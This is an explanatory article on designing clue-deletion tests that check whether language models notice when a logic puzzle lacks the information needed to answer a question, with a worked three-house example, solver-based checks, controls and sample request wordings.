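# Deleting clues from puzzles to test whether language models notice missing information

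## How a missing clue leaves a puzzle with several solutions

A clue-deletion test checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, notices that a problem lacks the information needed to answer it. The tester takes a logic puzzle with exactly one solution, removes a clue that the answer depends on, and asks the same question. Several solutions now fit the remaining clues. If these solutions give different answers to the question, a careful solver says that the clues don't determine the answer.

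People often leave out necessary information outside puzzles too. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. A model can ask for the weight, or assume one and calculate a dose. Puzzles are an artificial way to study that choice, but a computer can list every arrangement that a puzzle's clues allow, which leaves little room for dispute about whether information is missing.

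The simplest material is the logic grid puzzle. The magazine Life International printed the best-known one in December 1962. It has five houses in a row, fifteen numbered statements, mostly about the people living in them, and two questions at the end: who drinks water, and who owns the zebra? *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 such puzzles for testing language models, gives the general form. There are N houses and M attributes (name, drink, hobby and so on), each attribute has N possible values, and every value belongs to exactly one house. A clue is a statement that rules out some arrangements. A solution is a complete arrangement that satisfies every clue, and the solution set is all the solutions for a given list of clues.

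### A three-house example

Ann, Ben and Cara live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right, one person to a house. They own a cat, a dog and a fish, one pet each. There are four clues:

1. Ann lives in house 1.
2. The dog lives in house 3.
3. Ben lives immediately to the left of Cara.
4. Ann does not own the cat.

Without any clues, there are six ways to place the people and six ways to place the pets, which makes 36 arrangements. (Lin and colleagues' general formula is (N!)^M, which here is (3!)².) Clue 1 reduces the 36 to 12, and clue 2 reduces the 12 to 4. Clue 3 puts Ben in house 2 and Cara in house 3, which leaves 2 arrangements. Clue 4 leaves only one, in which Ann has the fish, Ben the cat and Cara the dog.

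Now delete one clue at a time, keeping the other three.

| Clue deleted | Solutions | The arrangements, house 1 to house 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | Ann-fish, Ben-cat, Cara-dog |
| 1 | 3 | Ann-fish, Ben-cat, Cara-dog; Ben-cat, Cara-fish, Ann-dog; Ben-fish, Cara-cat, Ann-dog |
| 2 | 4 | Ann-fish, Ben-cat, Cara-dog; Ann-fish, Ben-dog, Cara-cat; Ann-dog, Ben-cat, Cara-fish; Ann-dog, Ben-fish, Cara-cat |
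| 3 | 2 | Ann-fish, Ben-cat, Cara-dog; Ann-fish, Cara-cat, Ben-dog |
| 4 | 2 | Ann-fish, Ben-cat, Cara-dog; Ann-cat, Ben-fish, Cara-dog |

The row for clue 1 is the least obvious. Ben and Cara must still be neighbours in that order, so Ann is at one end or the other. If she is in house 3, she owns the dog, which makes clue 4 redundant because it only says that she does not own the cat. Either Ben or Cara can then own the cat, and the other owns the fish. Deleting one clue can therefore make another redundant, so it is hard to guess from the text how many solutions the puzzle will have.

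It is also hard to notice that a puzzle has more than one solution. *SymStep* (2026), a system for checking a model's deductions step by step, ran an automatic uniqueness check on its own puzzles and found two that each had two solutions, even though nobody had deliberately deleted a clue.

### Why a deletion never removes a solution

The original solution appears in every row of the table, and this is no accident. Write Sol(C) for the solution set of a list of clues C. An arrangement is in Sol(C) if it satisfies every clue on the list. Strike out a clue c, and whatever satisfied the whole list still satisfies the shorter one. Hence

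Sol(C) ⊆ Sol(C without c).

The two sets are equal when c is redundant, meaning that the other clues already imply it. Suppose the example had a fifth clue, that Cara does not live in house 1. Clue 3 already implies this, since somebody lives to her left, so deleting the fifth clue would not change the solutions. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), a set of grid puzzles in several languages, applies the same test when adding clues. Its generator keeps a proposed clue only if it changes the number of solutions, and stops when one solution remains. It then adds red herrings, which are statements that have no bearing on the answer, so deleting one would change the text without changing the solution.

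A statement follows from a puzzle's clues if it is true in every solution. Deleting a clue keeps all the existing solutions and may add others, so some statements may no longer follow, but no new ones will. This property is usually called monotony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes in terms of adding premises: whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

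In everyday reasoning, unlike in these puzzles, deleting a premise can produce a new conclusion. People told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but they withdraw that conclusion if they are also told that Tweety is a penguin. Removing the penguin premise brings the conclusion back. Filling a gap with the typical case is therefore often sensible, which is a difficulty for tests built on everyday questions. If a question leaves out a dog's weight, a model can use what it knows about dogs and assume an average one. Grid puzzles mostly remove this defence, since there is no typical owner of the fish, and that is one of the better reasons for using them.

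### An open puzzle can still have a settled question

More than one solution makes a puzzle underdetermined. It does not follow that any particular question about the puzzle has lost its answer.

Writing the puzzle formally shows the difference. Let each of the three people and three pets be a variable whose value is a house number, 1, 2 or 3. The three people must have different values, and so must the three pets. The clues become Ann = 1, dog = 3, Cara = Ben + 1 and Ann ≠ cat. Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) adds a target, the variable the question is about, and calls a problem underspecified if and only if the given information is not enough to infer the target's value. For "Who owns the fish?" the target is the person whose house number equals the fish's.

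One can apply the definition by writing down the answer each solution gives to the question and counting the different answers. If there is only one answer, the clues determine it, even if the puzzle has several solutions. If there are two or more, the question is undetermined.

| Clue deleted | Who owns the dog? | Who owns the fish? | Who lives in house 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Cara | Ann | Ben |
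| 1 | Ann or Cara | any of the three | Ben or Cara |
| 2 | any of the three | any of the three | Ben |
| 3 | Ben or Cara | Ann | Ben or Cara |
| 4 | Cara | Ann or Ben | Ben |

Without clue 4, the dog is still Cara's, but the fish could be Ann's or Ben's. Without clue 3, the fish is still Ann's, but the dog could be Ben's or Cara's. A clue is load-bearing for a question if deleting it leaves the answer undetermined, so clue 4 is load-bearing for the fish but not for the dog. The number of solutions is a poor guide to whether a clue is load-bearing. Deleting clue 2 leaves four solutions, the most of any deletion, but Ben lives in house 2 in all four, so clue 2 is not load-bearing for the question of who lives there.

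Whether a puzzle is still solvable after a clue is deleted also depends on the question. Without clue 1, "Who owns the dog?" has no determined answer, but the answer to "Does Ben own the dog?" is still no, because Ann or Cara owns it in every remaining solution. If the remaining clues still determine the answer to the tester's question, the problem is an ordinary solvable one, and a model should answer it rather than decline.

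Exam writers have long used puzzles with several solutions. Until August 2024, the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, had a section of "logic games". LSAC, the council that runs the test, publishes *analytical reasoning sample questions* that show the format: a short passage of conditions followed, in the real test, by five to seven questions. The conditions often allowed several arrangements, but the questions could still be answered. *AR-LSAT* (2021), a collection of these questions for testing computers, sorts them by type. The answer to a "must be true" question is a statement that holds in all the legitimate arrangements, and the answer to a "could be true" question is one that holds in at least one. In another type, the answer is an extra condition that would leave a single solution, which is the reverse of deleting a clue.

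Database researchers made the same distinction for data with missing records. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) describes a certain answer to a query as one that appears however the missing records are filled in, and a possible answer as one that appears in at least one way of filling them in. The data are complete enough for the query when the certain and possible answers are the same. Without clue 4, Ann and Ben are both possible owners of the fish, but neither is a certain one.

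*Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (Jakovác and Telcs, 2026) defines underdetermination so that two solutions count as different only if they differ in something relevant to the task. By that definition, the example without clue 4 is not underdetermined for someone who only wants to know about the dog. Using separate terms for the puzzle and the question seems clearer, since one puzzle can have several questions, but the idea is the same.

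A puzzle with several solutions is still answerable if the request is for any arrangement that fits the clues. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, removed clues from 48 ZebraLogic puzzles until two, three or four solutions remained, then told the models that any solution satisfying the facts was acceptable. Under that instruction, a single arrangement that fits is a fully correct reply, even with no caveat. If the request were for *the* arrangement, the model should warn the user that the clues allow more than one.

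### Other ways for a problem to have no answer

Missing information is easy to confuse with several other faults, and test sets often mix them.

Contradictory clues leave no solution. For example, adding "Cara owns the cat" to the example's four clues empties the solution set. Deleting a clue can't do this, because the original solution still fits the remaining clues, so creating a contradiction requires adding or altering one. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a method in which a reasoning model (a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers) designs a contradiction and works it into a solvable mathematics problem. Detecting contradictions and detecting missing clues probably require different skills. In a contradictory problem, the solver has to notice that two things in the text conflict. A missing clue leaves no such evidence in the text,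 so the solver has to finish the deduction, find that it doesn't settle the answer, and conclude that the fault is in the problem and not in its own reasoning. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 274 items that covers both missing and conflicting premises, so a single score on it does not show which of the two a model handles well.

Li and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from underspecification. An ambiguous problem has several readings, each of which may have a good answer, while an underspecified problem has no answer even after the reader has settled on one reading. The editors of Life International had to resolve an ambiguity in 1962, when they added a note that "right" in one of their statements meant the reader's right. Clue 3 of the example has the same weakness. If "left" is judged from the street, Ben is in house 2 and Cara in house 3. If it is judged by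 the occupants looking out, the two swap places and the dog is Ben's. These are exactly the two arrangements that remain if clue 3 is deleted, but the ambiguity can be fixed by explaining what "left" means, whereas the deletion can be fixed only by supplying a fact.

Then there is plain ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions that a model should decline into six overlapping groups:

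- questions with no agreed answer
- questions resting on a false premise
- questions about events too recent for the model's training
- questions of taste or personal viewpoint
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail
- questions where it is unclear what the user wants

Puzzles with a deleted clue belong to the group of questions whose context is missing a detail. More detail would settle the answer, which isn't true of questions with no agreed answer. The missing clue also differs from a gap in the model's own knowledge, which somebody else could fill by looking up the answer. Ann, Ben and Cara are invented, so there is nothing to look up.

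Jakovác and Telcs describe another case, in which the problem lacks the terms needed to answer the question. "How many metres is it from Ann's door to Cara's?" cannot be answered in the example, and restoring a deleted clue of the usual kind would not help, because the clues cover only positions and pets.

These categories overlap in practice. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) divides its unanswerable problems into five kinds. Key information is missing in 32% of them; one, for example, compares Samanta's points with Mark's and Mark's with Eric's but never gives an actual score. Another 49% have "ambiguous" key information. The rest have unrealistic conditions, ask about an object that the problem never mentioned, or lack a question. But in the printed example of ambiguity, a man gets "some" emails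 in the morning, five in the afternoon and eight in the evening, and the problem asks how many more he gets after the morning than during it. "Some" has only one sensible reading there, and the problem is underspecified by Li and colleagues' definition because the morning number is missing. The 32% therefore probably understates the share of problems with missing information, and anyone comparing results across test sets has to read the problems as well as their labels.

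### From unanswerable questions to deleted clues

Researchers were scoring programs on whether they declined to answer before today's chatbots. In 2018 the standard test of machine reading was SQuAD, in which a program read a paragraph and picked out the words that answered a question. Every question had its answer in the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, argued that this let programs choose whatever phrase looked most related without checking that the text supported it. Their SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs did not answer. Crowdworkers wrote each question to look relevant and made sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but does not name, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which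 the paragraph does name. On these questions, a program got full marks for declining to answer and nothing for any other reply.

About half of the wrong answers that programs and people gave to unanswerable questions were exactly the phrase the crowdworker had in mind as a tempting answer. Programs did much better on unanswerable questions produced by mechanical rules, with a best score at least 15 points higher than on the hand-written ones. Deleting a clue is also mechanical, but it still produces tempting wrong answers, because each possible solution contains a definite answer that fits all the remaining clues, and one of these is the answer to the original puzzle.

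Later datasets went beyond reading comprehension. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) gathered 1,032 unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora, and Sun and colleagues applied the approach to arithmetic, with 2,600 solvable word problems and 2,600 altered ones. The answer keys for all of these datasets rest on people's judgement. Three analysts had to agree that a Quora question was unanswerable, and three volunteers had to agree that an altered word problem was. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their own unanswerable questions, they found that 7% had an answer. For a puzzle, a solver replaces the human judges. A solver is a program that finds or counts solutions exactly, without using a language model. If it finds two solutions in which different people own the fish, the clues don't determine the fish's owner.

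Puzzles also allow a close comparison. The 2023 set took its answerable questions from different sources, picking those nearest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, so a model might tell the two groups apart by their subject or style. Kirichenko and colleagues made a closer comparison with three mathematics and science sets, keeping the solvable originals and making copies that removed all the context before the final question. However, a question with nothing before it may look odd at a glance. Deleting one clue from a list leaves a text that still reads like a complete puzzle, and the two versions form a matched pair that differs only by that clue.

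The test needs both the original puzzle and the altered one. A model that declines to answer every puzzle would do very well on the altered puzzles but fail the originals. A model that names the wrong pet owner in the altered puzzle may just be bad at puzzles. If it works out from all four clues that the dog is Cara's, and names Cara again without a caveat when clue 3 is removed, lack of skill is a much less likely explanation. One pair of puzzles can't rule that out, because a model that picked an owner at random would get the original right a third of the time.

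## Building the test: which clue to delete and how to check the result

A model can get any single pair right by luck, so a tester needs many pairs and must first decide where to get the puzzles. Magazines and websites have plenty, and a program can generate more.

Published puzzles are more varied and read more naturally, but a model may have seen them and their solutions during training. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) argues that as training text grows to the size of the web, it becomes nearly certain to contain at least one item from a published test. Memorisation usually makes a model look better than it is, but in a deletion test it can also make the model look worse. The original solution still fits the remaining clues, so a model that recalls it gives the same reply as one that overlooked the gap.

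The generators in BeyondBench draw each problem from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities for most tasks, and a solver then confirms that the problem has one solution or lists all of them. New puzzles stop a model from recalling a particular answer, but it may still have practised that type of puzzle, which Srivastava and colleagues count as genuine learning. ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles also came from a program, but they are now public, so generating new ones in the same format is safer than downloading the originals.

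Published puzzles also contain mistakes. Escamocher and O'Sullivan (2019), in *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior*, went through the 76 easy and hard puzzles on the website logicgridpuzzles.com. Seven had more than one solution, five of them in the easy category. An eighth had a clue about a label that did not exist in its category, and none of the five possible corrections produced an accepted solution. If a tester used the seven as solvable originals, a model that correctly reported missing information would lose marks. Puzzles that researchers write themselves have the same problem. The two faulty puzzles in *SymStep* came from a small handmade set, and the paper calls automated uniqueness checks mandatory.

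### How a generator keeps only the clues it needs

Lin and colleagues generate a ZebraLogic puzzle backwards, starting from the solution:

1. Choose the attributes and fill in the grid at random.
2. List the clues of the permitted types that are true of this grid, such as "The tea drinker lives in house 3" or "The coffee drinker and the tea drinker are next to each other".
3. Pick a clue at random and ask a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, whether the other clues still allow only one solution. If they do, discard the clue for good.
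4. Repeat until no clue can go without letting in another solution.

The random choice favours simple clues, such as those that place someone in a numbered house, so these are more likely to disappear and the finished puzzle takes more reasoning. The finished puzzles have 10.4 clues on average. (The printed pseudocode stops after the first successful removal, so anyone rewriting the program should follow the description in the text.)

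*MultiZebraLogic* and *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a paper on coupling two language models that includes its own zebra puzzles, instead build the list up, adding clues until one solution remains. A later clue can make an earlier one redundant, so both then prune the list. The pruning in *The Bicameral Model* restarts from the first clue after every successful removal, but one pass is enough. Deleting clues never removes a solution, so a clue that was needed in the longer list is still needed after others are deleted.

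Whichever way the program works, it produces a minimal list, which means that deleting any clue allows a second solution. The list may not be the shortest possible, because removing clues in a different order might have left fewer. The four clues about Ann, Ben and Cara form a minimal list.

Deleting any clue from a minimal list leaves the grid with more than one solution. Any two solutions differ in the placement of at least two values, so at least one question about the grid no longer has a single answer, but most others may still have one. Hou and Tang print a puzzle with three houses, names, nationalities and sports, from which they removed one clue. The remaining clues still put Arnold, a Swede who loves tennis, in house 1, Eric the Brit in house 2 and Peter the Dane in house 3, but they don't determine whether Eric or Peter loves soccer. Seven of the nine cells are the same in both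 solutions, so a tester who asked where the Dane lives would be labeling a solvable problem "unanswerable".

Questions about the same list can also depend on very different numbers of clues. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models give in when a user insists on a wrong answer, and used a solver to find the fewest clues that would refute each wrong answer. They wrote two questions for each of twelve clue lists in the ZebraLogic format, one where a single clue refuted the user's answer and one where it took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues together. Deleting a random clue is probably more likely to make the second kind of question unanswerable, though another combination of clues may still refute the wrong answer.

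### Choosing the clue

A clue picked at random may not be needed to answer the question. In the three-house example, three of the four clues are needed for "Who owns the dog?" and only two for "Who lives in house 2?". If the tester deleted a clue at random and labeled the question unanswerable, the label would be wrong a quarter of the time for the first question and half the time for the second. It is better to use a solver to check which clues are needed, by deleting each in turn, and then choose at random among those.

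Deleting some load-bearing clues leaves a much more visible gap than deleting others. If no remaining clue mentions Ben or Cara, for instance, swapping their names in any solution gives another solution. A reader can discover this without solving the puzzle, just by looking for names that appear in no clue. In the example, deleting clue 3 leaves Ben and Cara unmentioned, deleting clue 2 leaves the dog and the fish, and deleting clue 4 leaves the cat and the fish. Only deleting clue 1 gives no such sign, because it leaves just the fish unmentioned, and a puzzle with one solution can leave at most one value of each attribute unmentioned. Hou and Tang's printed puzzle also has a visible gap, since no clue mentions soccer or basketball.

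This is an exception to the rule that a missing clue leaves no evidence in the text, and it could inflate scores. A model might learn to look for values that no clue mentions, without checking whether the clues settle the answer. A tester can reject deletions that leave two values of an attribute unmentioned, or report their results separately.

If a puzzle isn't minimal, deleting one clue may not change the answer. IBM Research's *Ponder This Challenge* (2015) gives an example from Kakuro, a crossword with numbers in which every square belongs to one sum across and one sum down. The solver can work out any single missing sum, because the across sums and the down sums must have the same total. If two sums are missing, there may be more solutions. The same thing happens in the three-house puzzle if we add a fifth clue, "The fish lives in house 1". Either clue 4 or the new clue is then enough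 to determine who has the fish, so deleting one of them changes nothing, but if both are deleted, it could be Ann or Ben. Published puzzles aren't necessarily minimal, so a tester may have to delete several clues from one before any answer becomes impossible to determine.

If deleting one clue is enough, there are good reasons to stop there, because the two versions of the puzzle stay as similar as possible and the tester knows a single fact that would repair the altered one. Deleting more clues never rules out solutions and may add some, and it shortens the text, so the missing information becomes easier to notice.

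The number of solutions left changes what the item tests. With two solutions, a model can reasonably set out both, but it has to find the one alternative to notice the problem. With twenty, it will probably find a second solution however it searches, and listing them all would be tedious. Hou and Tang fixed the numbers in advance, with two solutions for 24 of their puzzles, three for 8 and four for 16. A deletion test should at least record the number for each item, so that nobody mistakes a difference between items for a difference between models.

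It should also record how many solutions give each answer. After clue 1 is deleted, Ann owns the dog in two of the three solutions and Cara, the original owner, in one. A model that replies "probably Ann" has noticed the gap but assumed the three solutions are equally likely, which nothing in the puzzle supports. That is a different mistake from naming Cara with no caveat.

### Checking the altered puzzle

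A solver can check a deletion by looking for a second solution and comparing its answer with the original one. It doesn't need to search for the first solution, because the original still satisfies the remaining clues after any deletion.

1. Write down the answer that the original solution gives to the question.
2. Add a condition that forbids every arrangement found so far, and ask the solver for another.
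3. If it finds one that gives a different answer, stop. The question is undetermined, and the two arrangements prove it.
4. If it finds one that gives the same answer, go back to step 2.
5. If there are no more arrangements, the question is settled. When the very first search finds nothing, the deleted clue was redundant.

The original solution to the three-house puzzle gives Ann the fish, Ben the cat and Cara the dog. With clue 3 deleted and that solution forbidden, the solver finds another, in which Ann still has the fish but Ben has the dog and Cara the cat. If the question is who owns the dog, the check ends here, because the two solutions give different answers. If the question is who owns the fish, both give Ann, so the solver has to search again. It finds no solution in which someone else owns the fish, so the answer is still Ann.

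This can be slow if many solutions share the same answer. It is quicker to forbid the answer instead of the arrangement. Without clue 2, for example, there are four solutions, and Ben lives in house 2 in all of them. The step-by-step method has to find the three new ones and then fail to find a fifth. The quicker method adds the condition "Ben does not live in house 2" and searches once. Clue 1 puts Ann in house 1 and clue 3 then puts Ben in house 2, which contradicts the added condition, so no solution has a different answer.

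Williams (2026), in *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough*, describes a version for Sudoku that looks for the solution most unlike the known one. Each possible placement of a digit in a cell is a variable that equals 1 if the digit is there and 0 if it isn't. A placement in the known solution scores −1 and any other scores +1. The known solution fills 81 cells, so it scores −81, and the puzzle has only one solution if and only if no solution scores higher. The three-house puzzle has six placements, three people and three pets, so its original solution scores −6. Without clue 4, the other solution keeps the three people and the dog in place but swaps the cat and the fish. It scores −4 + 2 = −2, which is higher than −6, so the deletion has allowed a second solution. The method also helps in choosing a question, because any cell where the two solutions differ is undetermined. Cells where they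 agree need a further check, because a third solution might differ there.

A check that only looks for contradictions will let through every silent guess that happens to fit the clues. *SymStep*'s verifier tests each statement a model makes against the statements already accepted, and the paper states that a fabricated claim can pass if it contradicts none of them. Without clue 3, for example, both "Cara owns the dog" and "Ben owns the dog" would pass. Showing that a statement follows from the clues requires adding its opposite to them and confirming that no solution remains.

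### How hard it is to find a second solution

Puzzle designers also have to check for a second solution, but they hope there isn't one. Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, studied this as the "Another Solution Problem": given a puzzle and one of its solutions, find a different one. They proved that for general versions of Slither Link, Cross Sum (Kakuro) and Number Place (Sudoku), even when one solution is known, no general method makes finding another easy unless a great many other hard problems are easy too.

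Such a puzzle is called ASP-complete. *ASP-Completeness Proofs of Puzzles Using the T-Metacell Framework* (2025) defines the term for NP search problems, which are problems whose solutions are quick to check. One of these problems is ASP-complete if every other one can be translated into it quickly, with the solutions of the two matched one to one. A fast way to get from a first Sudoku solution to a second would therefore give a fast way to find second solutions to all the other problems. Finding another solution stays NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class, however many solutions one already has, and counting the solutions is at least as hard.

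Lin and colleagues note that ZebraLogic puzzles are NP-complete, but that result is about finding a first solution, and the difficulty of finding a first solution doesn't determine the difficulty of finding a second. For example, anyone who has found a round trip that visits every city once can easily get another by travelling it backwards. Egidy, Glaßer and Godau, in *The Complexity of Computing Second Solutions*, prove that for any two levels of difficulty, there is a problem with one level for its first solution and the other for its second. Their proof uses artificial problems, so it doesn't settle how hard it is to find a second solution to a zebra puzzle.

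These results are not a serious obstacle for the tester, because they describe how the work can grow as puzzles get larger, and test puzzles are small. The largest ZebraLogic puzzles have six houses and six attributes, which allows (6!)⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, arrangements before any clue applies. That is far too many to list, but Lin and colleagues' program still checked that the solution was unique each time it tried to remove a clue.

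How much extra work the model must do depends on how it solves the puzzle. If every step of its deduction is forced, it has already ruled out all other solutions and doesn't need a second search. If it tries a placement and finds that it works, it has shown only that one arrangement fits, and it must go back and try the alternatives. A model can therefore score well on ordinary puzzles with a method that can't detect a missing clue.

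### Controls

Testing the model on the original puzzle shows whether it could solve the puzzle at all, but the altered version is also shorter. A model might abstain more often when there are fewer clues, even if no necessary information is missing. To control for this, the tester can add a third version with a redundant clue deleted, which makes the puzzle shorter but still solvable.

A minimal puzzle has no redundant clue, so the tester must first add one. The clues the generator discarded are a convenient source. For example, the five-clue version of the three-house puzzle ends with "The fish lives in house 1." If the tester deletes that clue, Cara still owns the dog, but if the tester deletes clue 3 instead, the dog could be Ben's or Cara's. Both copies have four clues, and a careful solver will answer the first and abstain on the second. If a model abstains equally often on both, it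 is not reacting to the missing information.

The irrelevant statements in *MultiZebraLogic* could serve the same purpose, and they are labelled in the published data. One example is that the person who plays handball knows that snails are molluscs. But such statements make puzzles harder. In puzzles about Danish open sandwiches, with four objects and five attributes, adding five irrelevant statements lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, by 15 percentage points, give or take 7. If one version of a puzzle contains more irrelevant statements than another, the extra statements may explain a difference in the replies.

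A further control replaces the deleted clue with one that leads to a different answer. Hou and Tang's 48 puzzles have 136 solutions in total, and for each solution they wrote one extra clue that rules out the others. In the three-house puzzle, one could replace "Ann does not own the cat" with "Ann owns the cat". Ann owns the fish under the first clue and Ben owns it under the second, while without either clue the owner can't be determined. A model that names Ann in all three versions is not using the clue. This control is particularly useful for puzzles the model might have memorised, because the replacement makes the memorised answer wrong.

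The test also needs puzzles that look as if information is missing when it isn't. In the classic example, which *Cognitive Misers* credits to the computer scientist Hector Levesque, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The choices are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

We aren't told whether Anne is married, but the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. More than 80 per cent of people get it wrong, according to University of Toronto Magazine, and people usually conclude that there isn't enough information, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense*.

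In grid-puzzle terms, the problem has two solutions, but the answer to the question is the same in both. A model that abstains whenever it meets an unknown will fail this control. It is more demanding than asking about the dog when only the fish is in doubt, because Anne's status matters to the reasoning in each case, and the model has to compare the cases to see that her status doesn't change the answer.

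Levesque's problem also has matched versions that really are undetermined.

| Fact deleted | Cases to consider | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | Anne married or not | yes in both |
| George is not married | Anne and George each married or not | yes in three; no if both are married |
| Jack is married | Jack and Anne each married or not | yes in three; no if neither is married |

These versions are worth including because the original is widely known. A model could have learned that the answer to the problem about Jack and Anne is "yes", but a confident "yes" is wrong when either fact is deleted. New problems with the same structure but different names and a property other than marriage would be better still.

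### When the text and the constraints disagree

A solver checks a list of constraints, while the model reads a text prompt, and the clues in the two can differ. Hou and Tang audited their own work and found that an early version of their program removed clues from the constraints but still displayed them in the prompts, so the solver was counting solutions to a puzzle with fewer clues than the one the models saw. They repaired the program and generated new data for every ZebraLogic result they report. They also parsed each displayed prompt back into constraints, solved it, and required the solution set to match the intended one. Every deletion test should include this check of the displayed prompt. It also helps to read the finished text, since a list numbered 1, 2, 4 reveals that something is missing.

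Translating clues into constraints is easy for generated puzzles, because a program wrote the sentences from the constraints and can reverse the process. For published puzzles, a person or a language model has to do the translation. Escamocher and O'Sullivan entered the clues by hand, using fourteen types of constraint, and could not represent one puzzle because its clues referred to each other. Language models make mistakes when they translate. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) describes a system that translates zebra puzzles for a solver. In one reported failure, the system confused "animal" with "pet", and the translated puzzle had no solution, although the original did.

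That kind of error is easy to catch, because deleting a clue can never leave a puzzle with no solution. An error that makes a constraint too weak is more dangerous, because it produces the extra solution that the tester hopes to find. In clue 3 of the three-house puzzle, for example, Ben lives immediately to the left of Cara. A tester might write this as "if Ben is in house 1, Cara is in house 2, and if Ben is in house 2, Cara is in house 3." This rule doesn't restrict Ben from living in house 3, so the solver accepts an arrangement with Cara in house 2 and Ben in house 3, and reports that the complete puzzle has two solutions. Lin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the constraints have to rule out the last house in a row being to the left of any other, even though no clue mentions this.

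Extra solutions can also be a harmless by-product of the translation. One of the published puzzles asked which computer Andrew had chosen, but Andrew did not belong to any category. Escamocher and O'Sullivan created a category for him, added four dummy labels to it, and fixed the order of the dummies to keep the solution unique. Without that order, the solver would count 24 solutions that all give Andrew the same computer and differ only in how the dummies are arranged. Counting the solutions would therefore wrongly suggest that information is missing, but comparing their answers would show that the question can still be answered.

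### Facts that nobody stated

Translating a puzzle accurately also requires deciding which background facts it assumes. In six of the puzzles that Escamocher and O'Sullivan kept, the numbered clues alone allowed more than one solution, and the missing fact was in the opening story. They added the story to the list as "Clue 0". A tester who skipped or trimmed the opening would accidentally create an underdetermined puzzle.

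The rules in the opening are premises too. The three-house puzzle begins by giving each house one person and one pet. If that sentence were missing, and any number of people and pets could share a house, Ann would still be in house 1 and the dog in house 3. But Ben and Cara could live in houses 1 and 2 or in 2 and 3, the cat in house 2 or 3, and the fish anywhere. The four clues would allow 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 arrangements. A test could therefore delete the opening rules, but they are a poor choice because readers of logic puzzles expect such rules and will probably assume them.

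A well-known version of the zebra puzzle, often called Einstein's riddle, depends on an assumption of this sort. It asks who owns the fish, but its clues mention only dogs, birds, cats and horses. In a 2001 python.org discussion, one participant objected that the riddle was unsolvable because there was no evidence that anybody owned a fish. Peters (2001), in *Einstein's Riddle*, replied that it has a unique solution if one assumes somebody does, and that such tests partly measure whether people find the most reasonable assumption. Another participant, quoted by Jorgensen (2001), in *Einstein's Riddle*, thought a test-taker would earn extra points for saying the puzzle can't be solved without an assumption.

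A deletion test can't use both marking schemes. A model that declines to answer because the puzzle never says anyone owns a fish gives the reply the tester wants on the altered puzzle, but it would give the same reply to the original, so its reply doesn't show that it noticed the deleted clue. ZebraLogic avoids the dispute by listing every value of every attribute before the clues and giving each house exactly one value per attribute.

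Levesque's problem also has a loophole. The proof that the answer is yes assumes that Anne is either married or unmarried. Someone who thinks of a widow as neither could defend "cannot be determined". Asking whether a married person is looking at a person who is not married removes the loophole.

The most important assumption is how to treat facts that the puzzle doesn't state. In many everyday lists, whatever is absent is false. If a timetable shows no train at 9:40, there isn't one. Logicians and database designers call this the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, an absent fact is merely unknown. The choice can determine whether deleting a clue leaves the question undetermined. If Levesque's problem omits the fact that George is unmarried, the answer is undetermined under the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, only Jack is married, so he is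 looking at an unmarried person and the answer is yes. If the problem instead omits the fact that Jack is married, the closed-world assumption makes everybody unmarried and the answer is no. A model that gives these answers may be applying the closed-world assumption rather than overlooking the missing clue.

Grid puzzles mostly avoid this problem. In the three-house puzzle without clue 3, nothing states that Ann, Ben or Cara owns the dog. If unstated facts counted as false, nobody would own it, which contradicts the rule that each of them has one pet. Only the open-world reading is therefore possible. For problems about properties that people may or may not have, the tester has to state in the text which reading applies.

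Williams notes that Sudoku puzzles typically come with an assurance that the completed grid is unique, and Escamocher and O'Sullivan make a single solution part of the definition of a valid grid puzzle. Deleting a clue that the puzzle needs for a single solution makes that assurance false. If the altered text still contains a sentence such as "There is only one solution", the tester has introduced a false statement as well as removed a clue, and a model that relies on the sentence will treat a second solution as an error in its own reasoning. The tester has to remove the sentence from both versions of the puzzle so that they differ only by the deleted clue.

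## Wording the request and the replies it allows

The wording of the request sent with each puzzle in a matched pair affects how often a model abstains. For example, when clue 3 is removed from the three-house puzzle, the dog could be Ben's or Cara's. The tester must send the same request with this version and the original, so any statement in the request about missing information has to be true of both.

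| Request | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| No mention of missing information | Who owns the dog? |
| Warning | The clues may not contain enough information to answer. If they don't, say so. Who owns the dog? |
| "Unknown" option | Who owns the dog? Choose one: Ann, Ben, Cara, Unknown. |
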